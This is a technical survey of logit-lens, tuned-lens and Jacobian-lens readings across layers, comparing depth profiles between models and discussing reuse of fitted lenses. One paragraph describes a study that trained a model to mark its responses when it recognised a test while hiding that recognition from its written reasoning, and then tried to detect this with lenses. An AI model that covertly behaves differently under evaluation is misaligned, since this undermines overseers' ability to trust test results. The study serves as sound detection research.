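*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped models, follows the safer convention of applying the lens only after each complete pass. It also distinguishes the average of the prompts' individual peaks from the peak of their average curve. Suppose a target's probability is 0.9 after pass 3 on one prompt and after pass 5 on another, and 0.1 after every other pass. The average of the peaks is then 0.9, but the peak of the average curve is 0.5. The study also pairs its lens readings with interventions.

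Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tested Huginn, which repeats a block of four core layers, on 100 short arithmetic problems such as "(9 + 8) * 2". They tracked the average rank of the token the model finally chose, which rose and fell with every repetition. With the logit lens, the rank was consistently poor after the fourth core layer and much better after the other three. The pattern reversed with a coda lens, which runs the state through the model's two closing layers before decoding it.

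In one example, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth core layer as "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded it as 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output is unusual because it has to work as input to both the next repetition and the coda. The coda lens's results may also have a simple explanation in training, where the coda only ever receives the fourth layer's output.

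Plotting every virtual layer therefore gives a zigzag, while plotting one core layer per repetition gives a smoother curve that depends on the layer chosen. Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning by using the logit lens on the third core layer and the coda lens on the fourth. They followed 67 problems the model answered correctly, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where 6 is the intermediate result and 7 the answer. Both tokens rose quickly in rank in the early repetitions, and the intermediate result didn't come before the answer. But they had chosen these layers because their readings best matched the final prediction, and that choice could favour the answer over the intermediate result.

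Wang and Reid's results seem to conflict with this. In their data, the next token's average probability within each repetition is highest after the last core layer, where Lu and colleagues found the worst ranks. The two studies used different prompts and measures. Wang and Reid found average probabilities of 0.02 to 0.045, which can come from a few positions where the lens gives the token a high probability, while an average rank depends heavily on the positions where the lens ranks it worst. Running both measures on the same prompts would help show whether the findings conflict.

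Wang and Reid think Huginn is readable throughout its core because training varied the number of repetitions, so the output matrix had to work with states from many depths. This may be part of the explanation, but the coda always came between those states and the matrix, so training never required the raw states to be readable without the coda.

Huginn feeds the encoded prompt back in at every repetition, which also gives a steady profile an unusual cause. On some prompts, an unstated answer stayed readable through all 16 repetitions because the model recomputed it each time instead of storing it. When Wang and Reid cut off the prompt from repetition 8 onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is roughly chance.

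Looping affects fitted lenses too. A Jacobian lens aimed at Ouro's final state showed only punctuation in the first three loops, because that was the wrong state to aim at. Wang and Reid then fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, those lenses showed words for footwear in the first loop and "Italy" from the second.

### Parallel streams, state-space and diffusion models

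With several other designs, a researcher has to make choices before plotting a profile. This and the points below are deductions from the models' formulas, not lens results.

Some transformers keep several parallel residual streams and mix them between layers, combining them into one vector only at the end. With four streams, there are four states to decode at each depth, plus any combination of them. Applying the model's own final combination at every layer is the closest equivalent of the logit lens. This could miss a token held in one stream if the combination gives that stream little weight.

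A state-space model replaces attention with a memory that each layer updates from token to token. Many of these models also have a residual stream, so the lens can run unchanged. However, the lens doesn't read the memory, which doesn't have the shape the unembedding needs. A poor rank at one position could mean that the information is in a layer's memory but hasn't yet reached the stream. Hybrid models mix attention layers with state-space layers. If their profiles zigzag, it would make sense to plot the two kinds of layer separately, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn's core layers.

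Text diffusion models start from masked or corrupted text and revise many positions at once over several steps. Each step is a full pass through the layers, so a profile must track both the step and the layer. In the versions that restore masked tokens, the target is the token at the same position, as in BERT. Echoing an unmasked token is often correct in these models, so an echo count designed for GPT-2 would wrongly treat it as a failure.

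### An acceptance test

A researcher can run the following test on a new model before looking at any profile of interest. All of it except the last-layer check needs a few thousand token positions of ordinary text, separate from the prompts in the main experiment.

1. **Reproduce the output.** Decode the final state and compare all the logits with the model's own, including any bias, scaling or cap. In a looped model, also check that there is one stored state per virtual layer.
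2. **Measure the bias at every layer.** Low bias isn't enough to pass a layer, so also record how often the lens's top token matches the model's final choice.
3. **Count the echoes.** Find the share of positions where the top-ranked token is the input token, leaving out positions where the model's final choice is also that token.
4. **Compare with a fitted lens.** If a tuned lens does well where the logit lens does badly, the state probably contains usable information in another form. The tuned lens must also beat a constant guess.
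5. **State the trusted layers.** Write them down, with the rule that selected them, before running the main experiment.

In a hypothetical example, a 32-layer model's most common output token makes up 6% of its choices, so always guessing that token would match the model's choice 6% of the time.

| After layer | Bias (bits) | Echoes | Logit lens matches output | Tuned lens matches output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
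| 4 | 4.6 | 58% | 2% | 14% |
| 12 | 3.9 | 41% | 3% | 27% |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6% | 24% | 45% |
| 28 | 0.3 | 2% | 66% | 74% |
| 32 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At layers 4 and 12, the logit lens does worse than a constant guess and often echoes the input. The tuned lens does much better at layer 12, so a poor logit-lens rank there wouldn't show that the model lacks the answer. The logit lens is easily good enough at layer 28 but borderline at layer 20, where its predictions clearly depend on the text but match the model's output only about half as often as the tuned lens's do. A reasonable rule might require at least three-quarters of the tuned lens's match rate and an echo rate below 5%, which would exclude layer 20. These thresholds are a matter of judgement. The plot should still show the excluded layers, marked as such.

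If the study concerns intermediate concepts, the researcher should check the readings against cases where the concept is known, not against the model's final output. For example, the researcher could use questions whose unstated step is "Italy" and check at which layers "Italy" ranks better than a matched control. A layer could pass this test but fail the one for next-token predictions, so the researcher should also state which kind of token each layer is trusted for.

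## Comparing profiles and reusing fitted lenses across models

Suppose the lens gives sensible readings on two models, and the answer to the same question reaches rank 1 at 50% of the depth in model A and 75% in model B. B may compute the answer later, but the profiles would look the same if both models computed it at the same depth and B kept it for longer in a form that its unembedding scores poorly.

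### How the same computation can produce a gap

A constant offset is enough. Suppose that in both models the answer's logit starts 4 below that of its closest rival and rises steadily until it is 4 above. At a fraction $d$ of the depth, the answer's lead is

$$8d - 4$$

which reaches zero at $d = 0.5$. Now suppose that an early block in B adds a constant vector worth 2 extra points to the rival, and the last block removes it. Between those blocks the lead is $8d - 6$, which reaches zero at $d = 0.75$. The two models have identical outputs and make identical progress, yet their profiles differ by 25 percentage points. A change in direction can do the same, as with the rotating toy model.

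The tokenizer can also create a gap between the profiles. If A encodes the answer as one token and B splits it in two, B's profile usually tracks the first piece. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token fact became readable at a later layer than the rest, so the split alone could make the answer appear later in B's profile.

"Later" is ambiguous too when the models have different numbers of layers. Let A have 48 layers and B have 24:

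| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reaches rank 1 after | layer 24 | layer 18 |
| Fraction of depth | 50% | 75% |
| Layers still to run | 24 | 6 |

B reaches this point in fewer layers than A. Comparing depths as fractions of each model's total is right only if the number of layers a computation takes grows in proportion to the model's depth. If a step takes ten layers in any model, it takes up 21% of A's layers and 42% of B's.

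### Rank 100 in two vocabularies

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and some current models have 262,144. Rank 100 is the top 0.20% of the smaller vocabulary and the top 0.04% of the larger one:

$$\frac{100}{50{,}257} \approx 0.20\%, \qquad \frac{100}{262{,}144} \approx 0.04\%$$

To match the first share in the larger vocabulary, a token needs only rank 522.

Dividing the rank by vocabulary size puts both models in the same unit, but it can favor the model with the larger vocabulary. Suppose the larger vocabulary consists of the smaller one plus 211,887 tokens from other scripts, none of which scores well on an English prompt. If the target ranks 100th in both models, behind the same 99 tokens, the division makes its rank look five times better in the model with the larger vocabulary. It is fairer to rank the target within a fixed list of words that are single tokens in both models, such as 50 capital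 cities.

Cut-offs have the same problem. Ni and Zou counted the unstated step in a question (a country, city or university) as readable if it ranked in the top 100 tokens, which is between 0.04% and 0.08% of the vocabularies they used. When a model gave in to a wrong majority, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.6-27B had similar scores, 0.24 and 0.22 above a control. With a cut-off of 500, the scores were 0.56 and 0.41. Whether the two models differ therefore depends partly on the cut-off the researcher picks.

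These conversions correct the units on the axes, but they don't change what a lens can read. In the offset example, the 25-point gap would remain even if A and B had the same number of layers and the same vocabulary, because it comes from the relation between each model's middle states and its unembedding, which neither axis measures.

### Variation that comes from the lens

Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity by layer for the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture, training data and codebase. The curves varied more between models with the logit lens than with the tuned lens. Both plots covered the same models, so some of the variation with the logit lens must come from how well that lens suits each model.

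The remaining spread may understate the true difference between the models, because the tuned lens can hide differences that the logit lens would show or even exaggerate. In early layers, a tuned lens may fall back on the model's average output. These models have very similar average outputs, so this would pull their early curves together even if their early computations differed.

*JLence*, a reproduction of the Jacobian lens (J-lens) published as code, tracked the rank of "Paris" on a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, "Paris" reached rank 1 at layer 25 with the J-lens and at layer 31 with the logit lens. That is a difference of 14 percentage points of depth, though for only one model, prompt and token. A difference of that size could produce more than half of the 25-point gap between A and B if the J-lens were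 used on A and the logit lens on B.

### Reusing a fitted lens

A tuned lens or J-lens fitted on one model is most likely to work on another when the second is a further-trained version of the first.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B. They combined the LLaMA lens's layer maps with Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. On RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's training text, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna-trained lens's. On a set of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The copied lens also did much better than the logit lens.

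An increase of 0.3 bits per byte is large enough to matter. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.2 bits per token, so in the worst case the copied lens gives tokens drawn from Vicuna's output about 2.3 times less probability than Vicuna's own lens does. Oddly, the loss appeared on general text and not on conversations, where Vicuna should differ most from LLaMA. This is possibly because both lenses were trained on RedPajama, which gave Vicuna's own lens an advantage on RedPajama text that it lost on other text.

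Reusing a lens worked less well for Ni and Zou. They were studying the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-E4B, but the public J-lens came from the base model. They fitted a new lens on the instruction-tuned version, using 100 sequences of ordinary text, and kept the public lens as a secondary readout. The score for the unstated step was 0.237 with the new lens and 0.105 with the public one. Both scores were clearly above zero, so the qualitative conclusion held, but the public lens would have made the effect look less than half as large.

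The text used for fitting probably doesn't explain the drop. On Qwen3.5-4B, lenses fitted on dialogue, on mixed text and on 100 encyclopedia sequences gave readings within about 0.02 of the public lens's. Changing the checkpoint seems to have mattered more than changing the text, though this comparison is between two different models.

These results provide little evidence about unrelated models. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so most directions in the residual stream keep their meaning. Two models trained from separate random initializations don't share starting weights, so a direction in one needn't have the same meaning in the other. Their hidden states may also differ in size, in which case one model's lens matrices can't be multiplied by the other's hidden states.

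Matching sizes wouldn't help much, and the rotation result that Ashkboos and colleagues proved for RMSNorm models shows why. Take a model and rotate its whole residual stream by a matrix $Q$, adjusting the weights so that the output stays the same. Each state $h$ becomes $Qh$, and the unembedding becomes $W_U Q^\top$. Leaving the final norm aside, the original lens gives the scores $W_U A_\ell h$. Copying $A_\ell$ to the rotated model gives

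$$W_U\,Q^\top A_\ell\, Q\,h$$

This equals the original for every state only if $Q^\top A_\ell Q$ has the same effect on the logits as $A_\ell$. The plain logit lens always meets this condition because its $A_\ell$ is the identity, but a fitted lens generally does not, even though the two models compute the same function.

One can align two models before reusing a lens. Belrose and colleagues cite 2021 work in which an affine map was enough to join the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another with little loss. But estimating that map requires running both models on the same inputs, and by then one could have fitted a new lens.

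Reusing a lens also saves little time. *JLence* reports about 90 seconds to compute the full set of Jacobian matrices for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and about 20 minutes for Gemma-2-9b. Reuse makes most sense when the experiment calls for it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its response when it recognised a test, without mentioning the sign or the test in its written reasoning. They then asked whether a lens could reveal that recognition before the sign appeared. They used the base model's lens because one fitted after the training could have picked up the new meaning of §.

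### Borrowed layer ranges

A layer range is easier to reuse on another model than a fitted lens, since it only requires multiplying a percentage by the number of layers. Several 2026 papers do this with the range from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens gives good readings between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they warn that the transition is more gradual in some models and that the middle region sometimes contains smaller blocks.

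Braun and colleagues tried to predict wrong answers from how strongly a model's hidden state points towards words of doubt. They read the state at about two-thirds of the depth in three models: layer 40 of 60 in Gemma 4, 42 of 64 in Qwen3.5 and 27 of 40 in Magistral. Choosing the layer in advance kept them from picking the one that gave the best result. Their full score, which also uses the entropy of the model's predictions, beat every alternative they tried on all three models.

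They also computed the score at every layer afterwards. The part that depends on the lens varied substantially with depth and did best in the middle-to-late layers. On Qwen3.5, they repeated the sweep with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to read early layers more cleanly, but the early layers did no better. Two-thirds was therefore a workable choice for this signal in these models. The sweep can't confirm the boundaries at 38% and 92% because it uses one summary score, and it covers only one of their three random seeds.

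Donnelly and colleagues averaged each of 22 J-lens scores over layers 24–58 of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers, a range converted from the one used for Sonnet. Like Braun and colleagues, they fixed the range without looking at their labels. None of the scores reliably predicted the § sign. The failure could have come from the range, the base model's lens or the single-token vocabulary. The borrowed range probably isn't the main reason, because linear classifiers whose layers the team chose on the base model itself were no more reliable.

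*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses layer 17, about halfway through its model, for 28 kinds of relation between a subject and an object. The paper cites the Sonnet finding and also reports its own check, in which layer 17 was best for a related linear method on 15 of the relations. For the other 13, the best layer ranged from 5 to 23. The paper leaves a systematic test of the choice to future work.

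Ni and Zou borrowed no range. They chose layers separately for each of four models, on questions that they kept out of the main test. One rule accepted layers where the J-lens found the unstated step at a rate at least 0.5 above the control. When that rule selected too little, they required a lower rate and a clear lead over the logit lens. Converted to percentages of depth, the two rules give:

| Model | Unstated step readable at the higher rate | Lower rate, but clearly ahead of the logit lens |
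|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75–97% | 75–91% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 98% only | 83–88% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79–98%, except one layer | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 56–75% |

No depth works for all four models under either rule. In Gemma, the range from 38% to 92% covers 23 layers, but only five of them passed the first rule. An average over the borrowed range would therefore consist mostly of layers where this kind of information is hard to read.

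This doesn't refute the Sonnet range, which Gurnee and colleagues located with measures of whether any tokens stand out. Ni and Zou instead looked for one particular country, city or university at one position. A range found with general measures shows where the lens produces something coherent, but not where a particular fact will be readable, even in the same model.

### Replications on open models

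*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, reports an independent replication on Qwen3.6-27B. The reviewer, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They left out each prompt's first four tokens because those tokens' states were unusually large.

The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a form the J-lens can partly read, and the replication supported the core claims. The tests with several languages and with spelling errors worked. The word association test scored poorly, but the reviewer counted it as a success because the relevant words ranked well above others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and the reviewer thought this could be due to a mistake in the experiment or a weaker model. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits could also lower the arithmetic score, because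 an intermediate result of 42 would then have no token of its own.

The replication's least clear results were the ones that matter most for comparing depths. Gurnee and colleagues had divided Sonnet 4.5 into three regions by comparing the J-lens's token directions between layers, but the same analysis of Qwen showed four or five overlapping bands with less distinct edges. In the Claude models, swapping an intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, whereas in Qwen swapping the answer always worked better. The replication therefore gives no depth for the intermediate step to compare with Claude's. The reviewer suspected that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related.

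*JLence* covers four smaller models. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, "Paris" entered the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier with the J-lens than with the logit lens. These are the details, with ranks counted from 1:

| Model | "Paris" with the J-lens | "Paris" unreadable with the logit lens until |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | rank 3–5 in layers 7–13 | about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | rank 12–62 in layers 8–10 | about layer 22 |
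| Gemma-2-2b | rank about 90 in layers 7–8 | about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | rank 1 at layer 25 | layer 31 |

The early readings need a control. Rome, Venice and Italy also appeared in the middle layers, and the prompt ends with "the city of", so part of the good rank may be common to cities in general. The readings also come from only one prompt.

*JLence* also adapted a layer range from one model to another. It swapped "France" for "China" in layers 9–19 of models with about 28 layers, then scaled the range to layers 14–29 for the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, the swap changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, so the scaled range included layers where the intervention works. But the swap was less specific to France there than at the same relative depth in Qwen2.5-7B. It also changed Germany's capital to Beijing, with a probability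 of 0.72, while Beijing stayed near 0.005 on the same control in Qwen2.5-7B.

The small models also did not reproduce the selectivity of the Claude results. When a swap replaced "Spanish" with "French", both Claude and the small models named the language as French, but the small models also continued the passage in French, while Claude kept writing Spanish. *JLence* attributes this difference to model size, but its method for removing groups of J-lens directions also differed from Anthropic's, which could also explain it.

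### What recurs across families

The best argument for applying conclusions from one model to another is that the same coarse pattern recurs across models. In Claude, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, the J-lens's top token almost never matches the output in early layers, matches it gradually more often through the middle layers, and does so much more often near the end. Family words became readable at around two-thirds of the depth in every model family that Curth and colleagues tested. Braun and colleagues got useful scores from three models at the same relative depth, without adjusting that depth for any of them.

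Any such curve has to start low, because the first state contains little beyond the current token, and end at 100%, because the lens and the model agree by construction at the last layer. The long, slow middle section and the unstated intermediate concepts found there aren't guaranteed, so seeing both in several models is informative. But these models aren't fully independent cases, since they have similar architectures and probably learned from much of the same text.

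This is good evidence that other models of the same general kind have middle layers worth reading, so it makes sense to start a search there. It does not establish which layer a given step happens at, because the boundary can move by ten or twenty percentage points while the overall shape stays the same. The gap between two profiles is often no larger than that.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

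Whether readings carry over matters most for closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't record. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well findings on one model predict findings on another. Their eleven models came from two open families, Llama and Qwen, and two closed ones, GPT and Gemini.

A model's log-odds on a yes-or-no question, $\ell$, is the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. It equals $z \cdot v$, where $z$ is the final normalised state and $v$ is the difference between the two answers' rows in the unembedding. Many commercial services reveal enough probabilities to compute $\ell$, so it can be measured on closed models too.

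The researchers compared log-odds over 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They then removed one sentence at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. The first comparison tests whether two models give similar answers, and the second whether the answers depend on the same sentences. They scored both with $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight line through the other's accounts for:

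| | Lowest pair | Median | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.097 | 0.718 | 0.956 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.031 | 0.451 | 0.826 |

When an open model stood in for a closed one, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. Two closely related models, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, produced both of the highest values. Models in the same family did not always agree well, since the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including larger Qwens.

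The agreement on log-odds also looks better than it is. Suppose two models average +2 on questions whose answer is yes and −2 on the rest, with a variance of 1 around each average, and the variation around the averages is unrelated between them. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the covariance is 4 and each total variance is 5, which gives

$$r^2 = \left(\frac{4}{5}\right)^2 = 0.64$$

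The score looks high even though the models agree only on which answer is right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the overall score was 0.66, but it fell to 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement on the effects of sentences could exceed agreement on log-odds.

For open models, they could also look inside. Removing a sentence changes the final state by $\Delta z$, and the effect on the log-odds is

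$$\Delta \ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Pairs of open models agreed well on the size of the change, $\|\Delta z\|$ (median $r^2$ of 0.843), but poorly on its direction relative to the answer (0.201). Attention patterns matched best (0.904), but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in how removing sentences affected another model. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion, because attention requires full access to a model and looks very stable across models, yet it predicts the causal effects worse than deleting text does, which requires no internal access.

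These measures describe only the final state, but they are relevant to depth profiles because a logit-lens score depends on how a state aligns with the unembedding, and alignment was among the properties that matched least across the models. If deleting the same sentence moves two models' final states differently relative to the answer, there is little reason to expect their middle layers to match more closely.

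The study also used classification questions, which have a few possible answers known in advance, so agreement could be higher or lower on open-ended text. It could not include Claude or the GPT-5 models because their log probabilities are not available, so an outsider can't run even this test on the models behind the Sonnet range.

### A comparison that could support the conclusion

Two profiles alone can't show whether model B computes the answer later than model A. Each model needs its own lens, fitted in the same way. Wang and Reid fitted every lens in their three-model comparison on the same 1,000 prompts with the same code, so differences in fitting couldn't be mistaken for differences between models. The tracked words should be single tokens in both vocabularies, and both models should be able to answer the questions.

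Each model also needs a baseline profile from simple prompts, such as well-known phrases with a predictable last word. If every token becomes readable only late in B, the baseline will show it. Subtracting the baseline assumes that the lens delays simple and difficult answers equally. An offset favouring certain words could violate this assumption, so the simple and difficult answers should be about equally common words.

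One model of each kind isn't enough for a comparison. Suppose the next token reaches rank 1 at 46%, 50% and 61% of the way through the layers in three copies of A trained from different random seeds, and at 58%, 75% and 77% in three copies of B. The averages differ by almost 18 points, but the ranges overlap, and comparing only the 61% copy of A with the 58% copy of B would reverse the order. If models trained from several seeds aren't available, comparing several sizes from each family is a weaker substitute.

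The essential part is an intervention that locates the same step in both models. For a question with an unstated step, a researcher can swap the intermediate concept at one layer after another and record the last layer at which the swap still changes the answer. After that layer, the model has presumably finished using the concept. Invented results show how this separates the explanations:

| | A | B, if only readability differs | B, if the step comes later |
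|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reaches rank 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Baseline words reach rank 1 | 45% | 70% | 46% |
| Last effective swap of the concept | 40% | 41% | 64% |

The swap has to be comparable in size across models. Braun and colleagues scale their interventions to the length of the state, so that one setting means roughly the same thing in different models. A positive control is also necessary, because when an intervention has no effect, the model may not use the concept or the method may not have worked.

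The reading alone can't replace this step, because Ni and Zou found that two models with nearly the same reading responded differently to the same intervention, a difference their profiles didn't predict. After a model had switched to the majority's answer, they added the direction for the original unstated step to its state. In Qwen3.6-27B, this restored the original answer in 19% of cases, against 9% for a control taken from another question. In Gemma-4-E4B, where the unstated step was about as readable, it did so in at most 4%, no more than the control. Adding the direction for the answer itself worked in at least 66% of cases in every model, so the method could change the output. These tests were exploratory, the Qwen figures come from the strength that worked best, and adding the direction at one position may miss how Gemma uses the concept.
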